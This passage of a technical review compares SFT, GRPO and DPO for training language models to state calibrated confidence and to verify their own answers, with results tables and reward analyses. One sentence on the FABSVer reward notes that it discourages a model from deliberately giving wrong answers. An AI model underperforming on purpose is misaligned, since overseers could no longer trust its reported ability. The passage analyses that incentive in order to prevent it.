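| OpenAI Moderation | 86.5 / 4.2 | 88.5 / 11.3 | 88.9 / 7.6 | 5.6 |
| XSTest (unseen) | 83.0 / 9.0 | 84.6 / 15.3 | 85.4 / 10.3 | 7.3 |

The correction lowered GRPO's ECE for every model on every dataset, by 3.1 to 8.4 points. Accuracy stayed about the same, except that the 4-billion-parameter model lost 2.7 points on CommonsenseQA. SFT still had the lower average ECE on three of the four datasets. The measured ECE was higher than predicted in all twelve cases, with the largest gap on CommonsenseQA, so training either stopped short of the optimum or did not fully carry over to the test questions.

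A letter that follows reasoning can therefore have a graded probability if the loss trains that probability directly. Yaldiz and colleagues plot a wider spread of confidence after the correction but don't report AUROC, so it is unclear how much better the new values separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Confidence across the whole solution

Li and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about GRPO. In their comparison of SFT, GRPO and on-policy distillation on mathematics, GRPO produced the most useful confidence once the model had finished a solution. They measured confidence at every token of the solution and averaged it. At each position, they took the 20 most likely next tokens and calculated

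$$c = -\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \ln P_i$$

This number is high when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token, because the others have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms. With only two tokens in the sum, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.3, and 0.9999 and 0.0001 give 4.6. So the score differs even between tokens whose probabilities would all round to 1. It has no upper limit and isn't a probability, so it can rank solutions but can't be calibrated, and Li and colleagues did not report ECE.

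They sampled 256 solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. They then repeated the vote with only the most confident 10% of solutions, and also tried taking the answer from the most confident solution. The table gives averages over four sets of competition and school mathematics problems. Its first row is from a separate test, which used confidence at the first token to predict whether the majority vote would be right.

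| | Start | SFT | GRPO | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before reasoning | 0.594 | 0.526 | 0.320 | 0.644 |
| Vote of all solutions | 46.2% | 59.8% | 57.4% | 58.5% |
| Vote of the most confident 10% | 46.4% | 54.4% | 62.8% | 53.5% |
| Single most confident solution | 42.3% | 47.2% | 56.9% | 53.2% |

Filtering by confidence raised the GRPO model's accuracy by 5.4 points and lowered the SFT model's by the same amount. The size of GRPO's gain is uncertain because more than half of it comes from an 11.4-point rise on AIME 2025, a competition with only 30 problems. That rise amounts to between three and four more problems solved. Accuracy on AMC 2023 didn't change. The 3.5-point gain on MATH500 is firmer evidence because that benchmark has 500 problems.

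Confidence favoured right solutions in both the SFT and GRPO models, but choosing the most confident solution improved on a vote only for GRPO. Li and colleagues report accuracy before any filtering or voting, which appears to be the average for single solutions. On the two AIME competitions and AMC 2023, choosing the most confident solution raised accuracy from this baseline of 28.9% to 36.8% for SFT, and from 31.2% to 48.9% for GRPO.

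SFT worked better than GRPO for judging solutions the model was still writing. Li and colleagues stopped solutions early when the model's recent confidence fell below a threshold. With 30% of the original tokens, the SFT model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 18.8% to 26.9%. The GRPO model's accuracy rose from 21.6% to a peak of 25.1% with half the tokens, then fell to 22.9% with 30%. The GRPO model's confidence was almost the same for right and wrong solutions at the start and diverged only after the model had committed to an approach, so a strict threshold stopped many solutions too soon.

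Measuring confidence over only the last 40% of each solution raised the average accuracy of the GRPO model's filtered vote slightly further, to 63.3%. Li and colleagues chose that portion using results from AIME 2024, which is also one of the four test sets. This doesn't seem to have inflated the average, because accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 36.7% to 33.3%, while accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 40.7% to 46.0%.

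The GRPO model's confidence before reasoning predicted correctness worse than chance on all four test sets. An AUROC of 0.320 means that the model was usually more confident on problems it went on to get wrong. Reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.680, higher than any other model's. The first token therefore contains information about difficulty, but in the opposite direction from what a user would assume. That token is only the opening word of the solution, and a predictable opening need not mean an easy problem.

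### How both results can be true

Yaldiz and colleagues tested calibration, while Li and colleagues tested discrimination. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* reports that GRPO can raise confidence in both right and wrong solutions. If confidence in the right ones remains higher, the scores would still be good for choosing between solutions but unreliable as probabilities.

It also matters where in the output confidence is measured. The model writes the final letter after it has settled on an answer. Earlier tokens include the points where it was choosing between approaches, and less certain choices there lower the average confidence for the whole solution. An average over thousands of tokens can therefore preserve differences in confidence that have disappeared by the final letter.

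*Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) suggests why GRPO might widen the gap between right and wrong solutions. Suppose four solutions in a group of eight are right and four are wrong. GRPO gives each right solution an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The four right solutions all end in the same answer, so that answer gets a total of +4. The wrong ones may end in four different answers, each with a total of only −1. After training, solutions leading to the right answer would contain the tokens whose probability GRPO has raised the most.

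This argument assumes that each token's score changes in proportion to those sums and that the effect carries over from the training problems to new ones. But it fits Li and colleagues' finding that the last part of a solution was the most informative in the GRPO model.

However, voting only compares solutions to the same problem. A user with one answer to each of a hundred different questions needs to know which answers to check, so confidence has to be comparable between questions. Li and colleagues tested this only before reasoning, and GRPO did worst in that test.

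### Verdicts that follow written reasoning

A model can also reason before it judges, checking a solution step by step and then giving a verdict of correct or incorrect. The probability of that final word, like that of the final letter of an answer, would probably show what the check concluded but little about how reliable the check was. Yaldiz and colleagues suggest applying their corrected loss to a verdict on a long answer, but they did not try it. Most studies of reasoned verdicts only count how many are right, so they don't measure calibration.

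Training a model only to answer does little to improve these verdicts. *FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of training Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. In results it takes from an earlier paper, reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers left the 1.5-billion-parameter model with 24.0% of answers and 26.8% of verdicts right, averaged over five test sets. On MATH500, one of the five, the figures were 55.3% and 54.1%. If the model had approved every answer, about the same share of its verdicts would have been right.

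Pan and colleagues' own method has the model write its reasoning, answer, check and verdict in one output, and GRPO rewards the combination:

| | Verdict is right | Verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 1 | 0.5 |
| Answer is wrong | 0.25 | 0 |

If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, approving it earns $p$ on average, and rejecting it earns $0.5p + 0.25(1-p)$, or $0.25 + 0.25p$. Approving therefore earns more when $p$ is above one third, so a fully trained model would approve many answers that are more likely wrong than right. The reward does discourage models from giving up on purpose, because rejecting a deliberately wrong answer earns 0.25, and rejecting an honest attempt with any chance of being right earns more on average.

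With this reward, the small model's verdict accuracy rose to 79.8%, and it got 26.6% of answers right. The improvement over answer-only training looks enormous, but a model that rejected all of its answers would already get 73.4% of verdicts right. The results on individual test sets are mixed:

| | Right answers | Right verdicts | Best result from a constant verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 56.8% | 81.0% | 56.8% |
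| AMC 2023 | 30.6% | 83.1% | 69.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 22.4% | 81.9% | 77.6% |
| Minerva | 18.7% | 61.4% | 81.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 4.6% | 91.7% | 95.4% |

The model clearly learned to recognise errors on MATH500 and AMC 2023, but on Minerva and AIME 2024 it would have done better by rejecting every answer.

Pan and colleagues also report that the model at first approved nearly all its answers, so its verdict accuracy rose only because its answers were improving. Once its answers were improving more slowly, the model could increase its reward only by spotting its mistakes, and verdict accuracy began to rise faster than answer accuracy. A training run that ends before this shift could therefore make GRPO look unable to teach self-assessment.

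The study lists an SFT model that got only 11.7% of its verdicts right. This is poor evidence against SFT, because the result comes from the same earlier paper and the model got only 3.6% of its answers right.

Chen and colleagues used GRPO to reward only the model's verdicts, not its answers. At every step, the current model solved a batch of problems, a program marked the solutions, and the model then practised judging a selection of them, half right and half wrong. Because the solutions came from the latest version of the model, it always learned from the kinds of mistakes it was currently making.

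The training improved the models' verdicts on their own solutions and changed how they solved problems. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 38.4% of problems, almost as many as a copy trained to solve them (38.9%), and wrote about a quarter as many tokens. In another test, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems. The model trained on verdicts recovered from these mistakes more often than the one trained on solving, which suggests it had learned to notice errors as it worked.

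Chen and colleagues also used the smallest model's verdicts to help choose among its sampled answers. After the model was trained on verdicts, this raised answer accuracy by 1.2 to 3.4 points on three test sets and made no difference on a fourth. The largest gain, on AIME 2025, amounts to one more problem solved. They measured the accuracy of the verdicts but not their calibration, which the balanced training data would be expected to harm. They did not compare GRPO with SFT or DPO.

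Training a model to answer questions can make it worse at judging its answers when it sees the reasoning behind them. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 14 million examples and then applied GRPO to several kinds of task. Each model judged its own outputs, seeing either the final answer alone or the full reasoning. With the full reasoning, the SFT model scored 83.3% on average. After GRPO on mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use together, this score fell to 58.1%, while the score with the final answer alone rose from 71.8% to 73.9%.

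The largest drop was on following instructions, from 72.3% to 27.5%. The paper attributes this to the judge approving outputs because the reasoning contains a good plan, even when the output fails to carry it out. That can't be the main cause if the score is the share of correct verdicts. The model followed 93.5% of the instructions correctly, so wrongly approving outputs could lower its score by at most 6.5 points. It must have rejected many correct outputs or failed to give a usable verdict.

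GRPO on tool-use tasks alone had the opposite effect and raised the average with reasoning in view to 91.1%, so the effect of answer training on reasoned verdicts depends heavily on the tasks. Tool-use tasks may be good practice for judging a solution because the model has to check the result of each step before taking the next.

### Learning from someone else's checks

SFT needs written checks for the model to imitate, and good ones are hard to get. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, got them by showing Qwen3-8B the reference solution, which often let it find errors it would otherwise miss. They then trained a copy of the model to write similar checks without seeing the reference, so that a solver could use them to revise wrong solutions.

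They compared several ways of training the copy. One was SFT on checks written by the informed model, and another was reinforcement learning with a reward for correct verdicts. In their own method, the copy wrote its own checks, the informed model supplied target probabilities for each token, and the copy was also rewarded for correct verdicts.

A checker trained with SFT did no better than an untrained one, and rewarding verdicts alone helped only slightly. With the combined method, the system solved 27.4% of hard problems after 20 rounds of checking and revising, compared with 20.6% with an untrained checker. On science problems that the solver had never solved in 32 attempts, the method raised accuracy from 1.5% without checking to 21.0%.

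Wu and Raghunathan blame SFT's failure on the source of its training text. During SFT, the copy learns to continue checks that the informed model started. When used, it has to continue its own checks, and one unfamiliar sentence can lead to others even less like the training data. They say they are not making a general claim against SFT. Their SFT checker also apparently received no reward for correct verdicts, so the combined method had another advantage besides learning from its own text.

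This result is compatible with SFT's success in Xie and colleagues' comparison, where the verdict was a single word. A model that writes only Yes or No produces no reasoning before its verdict that could contain errors, so the situations it faces match SFT's training examples as long as the answers it judges are similar to those in training.

Wu and Raghunathan describe their trained checker as better calibrated, but their evidence concerns which solutions it accepted. When it accepted the same share of solutions as the untrained checker, three to five times as many of them were correct. This is a large practical improvement in discrimination, but the study reports neither ECE nor a Brier score. Better feedback also accounts for some of the gain in solved problems. When the researchers replaced the verdicts with the true ones, the trained checker's feedback still added 3.2 points over the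 untrained checker's on hard problems.

None of these studies trained a model with DPO to judge its own answers. The closest comparison is *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026), which trained models to judge computer programs written by other models. Each example had two to five programs for the same problem, exactly one of which passed all the tests, and the model had to reason about them and pick that one. The study trained models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters and gave every method the same number of weight updates.

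GRPO was the best method in most evaluations, but its lead over DPO depended on model size. For small models, learning from fresh outputs mattered most, which favours GRPO. At 14 billion parameters, DPO with reasoning was competitive with GRPO while using less than a fifth of the compute, and removing the reasoning did more harm than removing the fresh outputs. Venkatkrishna and colleagues recommend DPO for picking the best program from the hardest lists, where the wrong programs passed at least 70% of the tests.

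The study measured how often the models picked the right program and how well they ranked the rest, so it has no result for calibration. Its task is also easier than self-assessment in one respect, because every list contains exactly one correct program. The model only has to find the best candidate, not decide whether an answer is good enough to accept.

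## Using the methods in sequence and rescaling afterwards

A developer can also combine the methods. Xie and colleagues recommend SFT after reinforcement learning, to undo saturation. SFT may also help beforehand, because reinforcement learning can only favour outputs that the model already produces. If a model gives a confidence of 0.9 after almost every answer, a reward for honest confidence can reinforce few other values.

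### Why a narrow range of confidence slows training

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* sampled ten responses per problem from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B on a large set of mathematics problems. The models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of the responses, and their confidence was high even when the answer was wrong.

The paper shows how this affects training. Suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$. Under the Brier penalty, stating $c_i$ earns on average

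$$u_i = -p(1-p) - (c_i - p)^2$$

If $J$ is the average of these rewards over everything the model might state, the push on the logit (the unnormalised log probability) of $c_i$ is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

A value that the model rarely gives therefore gets only a small push, however good it is. For example, if an answer has a 30% chance of being right and the model gives 0.9 in 98% of its outputs and 0.3 in the other 2%, the push towards 0.3 is 0.007. It would be 0.09 if the two values were equally likely. About 85% of groups of eight outputs would contain no 0.3.

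The honest value still gets the highest reward, so a narrow starting range delays reaching the optimum but doesn't change it. Yaldiz and colleagues make a stronger claim about answer letters, where they found almost no moderately confident outputs for GRPO to reinforce.

### Training labels with a spread of values

The paper's remedy is CalibSFT, a round of SFT before reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 50 responses from Qwen3-8B to each of 36,915 mathematics problems. They labelled each response with the average of its own outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of the 50 responses that were right. For a problem the model solves 30% of the time, a right response gets 0.65 and a wrong one 0.15, and the labels for all 50 responses average 0.30.

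Mixing the two numbers is a compromise. If the label were only the outcome, a model that couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would write the most common label, as in the earlier example of a pool with 70% correct answers, and claim certainty. With mixed labels it would write 0.85, which halves the error. If the label were only the success rate, it would write 0.70, but nothing in the labels would teach it to separate right and wrong answers to the same problem. In a test on eight sets of mathematics problems, the mixture did best:

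| Label | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.681 | 0.325 |
| Equal mixture | 0.797 | 0.177 |
| Success rate only | 0.733 | 0.199 |

Another test may help explain why ordinary SFT does badly with stated numbers. CalibSFT averages the loss on the confidence tokens separately from the loss on the reasoning, so that long solutions don't outweigh a two-digit score. With the same responses, this separation raised AUROC from 0.617 to 0.767 and lowered ECE from 0.277 to 0.169. This supports the earlier suggestion that Zhang and colleagues' SFT model learned little about its scores because they made up so few of its tokens.

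One step makes the labels more varied but worsens calibration. Because 61% of the labels were exactly 0 or 1, the researchers drew 349 examples for each of 100 label values, so the labels no longer matched the model's real success rates. After SFT, the model got 94.6% of the easy GSM8K problems right, but its ECE on them rose from 0.034 to 0.306. Its average confidence had probably dropped to about 0.64.

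### Reinforcement learning with and without SFT first

The researchers then ran five reinforcement learning methods with and without CalibSFT. RLCR comes from Damani and colleagues, and Rewarding Doubt from Bani-Harouni and colleagues. CoCA has the model state its confidence before it answers, DCPO rewards the confidence separately from the answer, and C3RL uses whole-number scores from 0 to 9. Rewarding Doubt starts from a model already trained for correct answers, so the researchers applied SFT between the two rounds of reinforcement learning.

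Each cell gives the result without SFT, then with it. The other tasks are eight sets of mostly factual questions not used in training.

| | Mathematics, AUROC | Mathematics, ECE | Other tasks, AUROC | Other tasks, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.719 → 0.799 | 0.344 → 0.142 | 0.657 → 0.612 | 0.469 → 0.255 |
| RLCR | 0.824 → 0.863 | 0.145 → 0.086 | 0.694 → 0.713 | 0.312 → 0.182 |
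| Rewarding Doubt | 0.811 → 0.870 | 0.169 → 0.143 | 0.699 → 0.739 | 0.240 → 0.189 |
| CoCA | 0.807 → 0.856 | 0.200 → 0.185 | 0.668 → 0.712 | 0.241 → 0.189 |
| DCPO | 0.782 → 0.851 | 0.122 → 0.104 | 0.681 → 0.728 | 0.324 → 0.173 |
| C3RL | 0.684 → 0.797 | 0.281 → 0.144 | 0.622 → 0.630 | 0.480 → 0.174 |

SFT improved both averages for every reinforcement learning method and raised average accuracy by one to two points. When the researchers repeated the RLCR and DCPO runs with three random seeds, the improvements were much larger than the variation between seeds.

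SFT alone was less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. On TriviaQA, it lowered ECE from 0.369 to 0.152, but AUROC fell from 0.758 to 0.641. The model became less overconfident, but its confidence scores were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. With RLCR after SFT, AUROC was 0.815.

The averages also include some losses, since ECE fell in only 61 of the 80 combinations of method and dataset. On HotpotQA, running SFT first cut RLCR's ECE from 0.198 to 0.109 but raised CoCA's from 0.060 to 0.114. AUROC hardly changed for RLCR (0.591 to 0.592) and improved for CoCA (0.564 to 0.616), so CoCA's confidence scores ranked its answers better even though they were less well calibrated.

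The comparison isn't matched for compute. Sampling the responses for SFT took about 147 GPU-hours and the fine-tuning about 9, while 200 steps of RLCR took 127. The whole sequence used more than twice as many GPU-hours as RLCR alone, although a developer can reuse the sampled responses for other runs. More steps of RLCR might have closed some of the gap in calibration, but they seem less likely to have closed the gap in discrimination, because AUROC on the training problems fell during RLCR, CoCA and DCPO even as ECE improved.

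### Runs in which GRPO left confidence unchanged

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, describe a more extreme case, in which none of the several GRPO configurations they tried on Qwen3-14B changed its stated confidence. They used TriviaQA questions, 32 outputs per prompt and a reward that combined correctness with a Brier penalty. In the longest run, of 437 steps, average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%.

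They then used SFT with labels from the model's own internal states. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations just before it writes its answer to predict whether the answer will be right. On TriviaQA, the probe had an ECE of 0.015, compared with 0.178 for the model's stated confidence. They sampled new responses, replaced each stated confidence with the probe's score, and fine-tuned the model on the result, after which it no longer needed the probe. Starting from the same checkpoint as the GRPO runs, SFT reached an ECE of 0.031 on TriviaQA with accuracy unchanged at 72.9%. On three other sets of factual questions, ECE fell from 0.542 before training to 0.135.

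This is weak evidence against GRPO. Xi and colleagues call their runs lightly tuned, and Damani and colleagues got good calibration from a similar reward. SFT also had better labels, since GRPO learned only from single outcomes. The gain came from those labels, because when Xi and colleagues ran SFT without replacing the confidence values, ECE was still 0.159 on TriviaQA and 0.522 elsewhere.

The reward for correcting overconfidence is small, which may help explain the failed runs. If a model is right 76% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.92, lowering that confidence to 0.76 would raise its average reward by only 0.16², or about 0.026, assuming the Brier penalty has its usual weight. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one adds far more.

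The narrow range of confidence can't be the whole explanation. Xi and colleagues also trained the same model with ConfTuner, whose loss is the negative of the expected Brier reward for each answer. Rare confidence values therefore get the same small push as in the formula above, yet ConfTuner reached an ECE of 0.048. Unlike GRPO, ConfTuner calculates that push exactly instead of estimating it from samples, and it trains only the final score. Sampling noise and the competing reward for correctness are more likely causes, though poor tuning could also explain the difference.

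In this test, about 22% of ConfTuner's outputs also mentioned a confidence during the reasoning, and in 28% of those the final score differed from that earlier figure by more than 20 points. After SFT on the probe's scores, the gap was that large in 0.1% of such outputs, because Xi and colleagues had changed both numbers in the training text.

A more accurate SFT label can produce a worse-calibrated model. Xi and colleagues compared two labels, the probe's scores and the model's success rate on each question, which is one of the two ingredients of CalibSFT's labels. The success rate was a more accurate estimate of how often the model would be right, but training on it gave an ECE of 0.227 on the unfamiliar questions, compared with 0.113 for the probe's scores. Both runs started from the base version of the model. Their explanation is that the probe's scores reflect only what the model's internal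 state contains, so the model can learn to reproduce them, but some of the variation in success rates is not reflected in that state, so the model can only memorise it.

### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

RLCR gives a single reward to the whole output. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes accuracy and calibration conflict. Their method, DCPO, splits each output into two parts. The reasoning and answer receive a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and only the words that state the confidence receive a reward for calibration. GRPO then compares the reward for each part with the rewards for the same part of the other outputs in the group.

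Their theoretical argument concerns an overconfident model whose right outputs tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. Making right outputs more likely then raises average confidence, while calibration seems to require lowering it. For a calibration loss $\ell$, Ma and colleagues show that the two updates point in opposing directions, with an inner product of

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\text{Cov}(R, \phi) < 0$$

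where $c$ is the average confidence, $R$ is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one, and $\phi$ is the confidence of each output.

However, this derivation treats accuracy as fixed when it calculates the calibration update, although the accuracy update raises it. Suppose half of a model's outputs are right, with confidence 0.95, and half are wrong, with confidence 0.85. Average confidence is 0.90, which exceeds accuracy by 0.40. If training makes 60% of the outputs right, average confidence rises to 0.91, but the gap shrinks to 0.31. In the derivation's setting, an accuracy update never raises average confidence faster than accuracy, because the difference in confidence between right and wrong outputs can't exceed 1. The conflict between the two updates therefore disappears for any loss that depends only on the size of the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

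A simpler reason to separate the rewards is that a single reward gives good reasoning less credit when the confidence after it is badly chosen, and gives a badly chosen confidence more credit when the answer is right. RLCR's reward also gives the model less incentive to improve its accuracy on hard questions, and DCPO restores the full incentive.

DCPO's confidence reward can itself favor miscalibrated confidence. The reward is minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. As in CalibSFT, the target is an equal mixture of success rate and outcome, with the success rate taken from the group. Ma and colleagues prove that their approach gives calibrated confidence under a strictly proper scoring rule, but the absolute difference isn't one. The expected reward is highest when the model states the median of the targets. If the model gets a question right 70% of the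 time and can't tell which attempts are right, that median is 0.85, while the calibrated confidence is 0.70.

They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and averaged the results over five test sets:

| | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

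DCPO improves on RLCR mostly in accuracy. Separating the rewards clearly helped DCPO, whose ECE was 0.258 without the separation. But using a single reward can't be the only reason for that result, because RLCR also uses one and had a much lower ECE. The absolute difference may be a poor choice when the rewards are combined.

It is unclear how much RLCR reduces accuracy. The GRPO model solved 60.4% of problems when it didn't have to state a confidence, about four points more than RLCR. When both stated a confidence, the difference was less than one point. In the CalibSFT experiments, which used the same starting model and the same source of training problems, RLCR was slightly more accurate than DCPO on mathematics (65.3% against 64.7%), and both were more accurate than training on correctness alone (64.2%). The trade-off that DCPO is meant to remove may therefore depend on the details of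 training.

### Rescaling after training

A developer can also correct the model's confidence values afterwards, without changing the model. The developer uses a set of answers with known outcomes to fit a curve that converts the model's confidence $c$ into a corrected confidence $c'$.

**Temperature scaling** divides the log-odds by a single number $T$:

$$\text{logit}\,c' = \frac{\text{logit}\,c}{T}$$

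A temperature $T$ above 1 pulls every confidence towards 0.5. For a DPO model trained to its optimum from an undecided reference model, setting $T = 1/b$ makes the same correction as the earlier formula for recovering the true share of correct answers.

**Platt scaling** also adds a constant:

$$\text{logit}\,c' = s\,\text{logit}\,c + t$$

The constant matters when a model's verdicts switch from No to Yes at the wrong point. Xie and colleagues' starting model switched at the point where about 30% of its answers were right. Temperature scaling can't correct this, because it can't move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it.

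**Isotonic regression** fits any curve that never goes down. It sorts the answers by confidence and merges neighbouring ones wherever accuracy falls as confidence rises. It can correct more complicated errors but needs more data to do so reliably.

When $s$ is positive, none of these methods can reverse the ranking of two answers. They can therefore repair calibration but can't add discrimination, and isotonic regression can reduce discrimination slightly when it gives different answers the same score. If a model is almost always certain, like the GRPO models of Yaldiz and colleagues, its scores may barely rank the answers, and rescaling might only produce something close to the earlier constant model.

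Xi and colleagues fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression to Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on TriviaQA, then applied the same curves to the other three question sets. The last row shows the SFT model that started from the same checkpoint.

| | TriviaQA, ECE | TriviaQA, AUROC | TriviaQA, Brier | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, AUROC | Other sets, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.184 | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
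| Platt scaling | 0.047 | 0.825 | 0.131 | 0.294 | 0.715 | 0.245 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.128 | 0.274 | 0.714 | 0.236 |
| SFT on the probe's scores | 0.031 | 0.926 | 0.096 | 0.135 | 0.774 | 0.154 |

On TriviaQA, isotonic regression gave a lower ECE than SFT without changing the model. The SFT model still had a much better Brier score because it separated right answers from wrong ones better. On the other questions, rescaling removed only about half of the calibration error. The model got 73% of the TriviaQA questions right but only 26% of the others, so a curve fitted to TriviaQA produced confidence scores that were too high for the other questions.

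### Comparing methods after rescaling

Rescaling takes little effort, so a training method that improves only calibration should be compared with it. For example, running SFT before RLCR nearly halved ECE on HotpotQA but left AUROC unchanged, so fitting a curve to a few hundred labelled HotpotQA answers might have done as well. The gains in AUROC on mathematics would be harder to achieve by rescaling.

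SFT, GRPO and DPO can be roughly compared on this basis using the confidence groups that Xie and colleagues published for TriviaQA without documents. The first row below estimates each model's Brier score from the average confidence and accuracy of its ten groups. The second row repeats the estimate after replacing each group's confidence with its accuracy and merging groups that are out of order, as isotonic regression would.

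| Estimated Brier score | Start | SFT | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before rescaling | 0.272 | 0.124 | 0.193 | 0.185 |
| After rescaling | 0.167 | 0.121 | 0.143 | 0.149 |

Rescaling removes about two thirds of SFT's lead over GRPO and just over half of its lead over DPO, and it puts GRPO slightly ahead of DPO. These estimates are somewhat optimistic because the rescaling curve was fitted and tested on the same answers. They still suggest that most of GRPO's disadvantage on this task came from the scale of the numbers the model gave its answers, and that SFT also taught the model to separate right answers from wrong ones better.

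A comparison of training methods should therefore report AUROC, along with ECE and the Brier score before and after rescaling. Researchers should fit each model's rescaling curve on the same separate set of questions. They should also test the curves on a task where the models' accuracy is different, because a correction fitted elsewhere is most likely to fail there.
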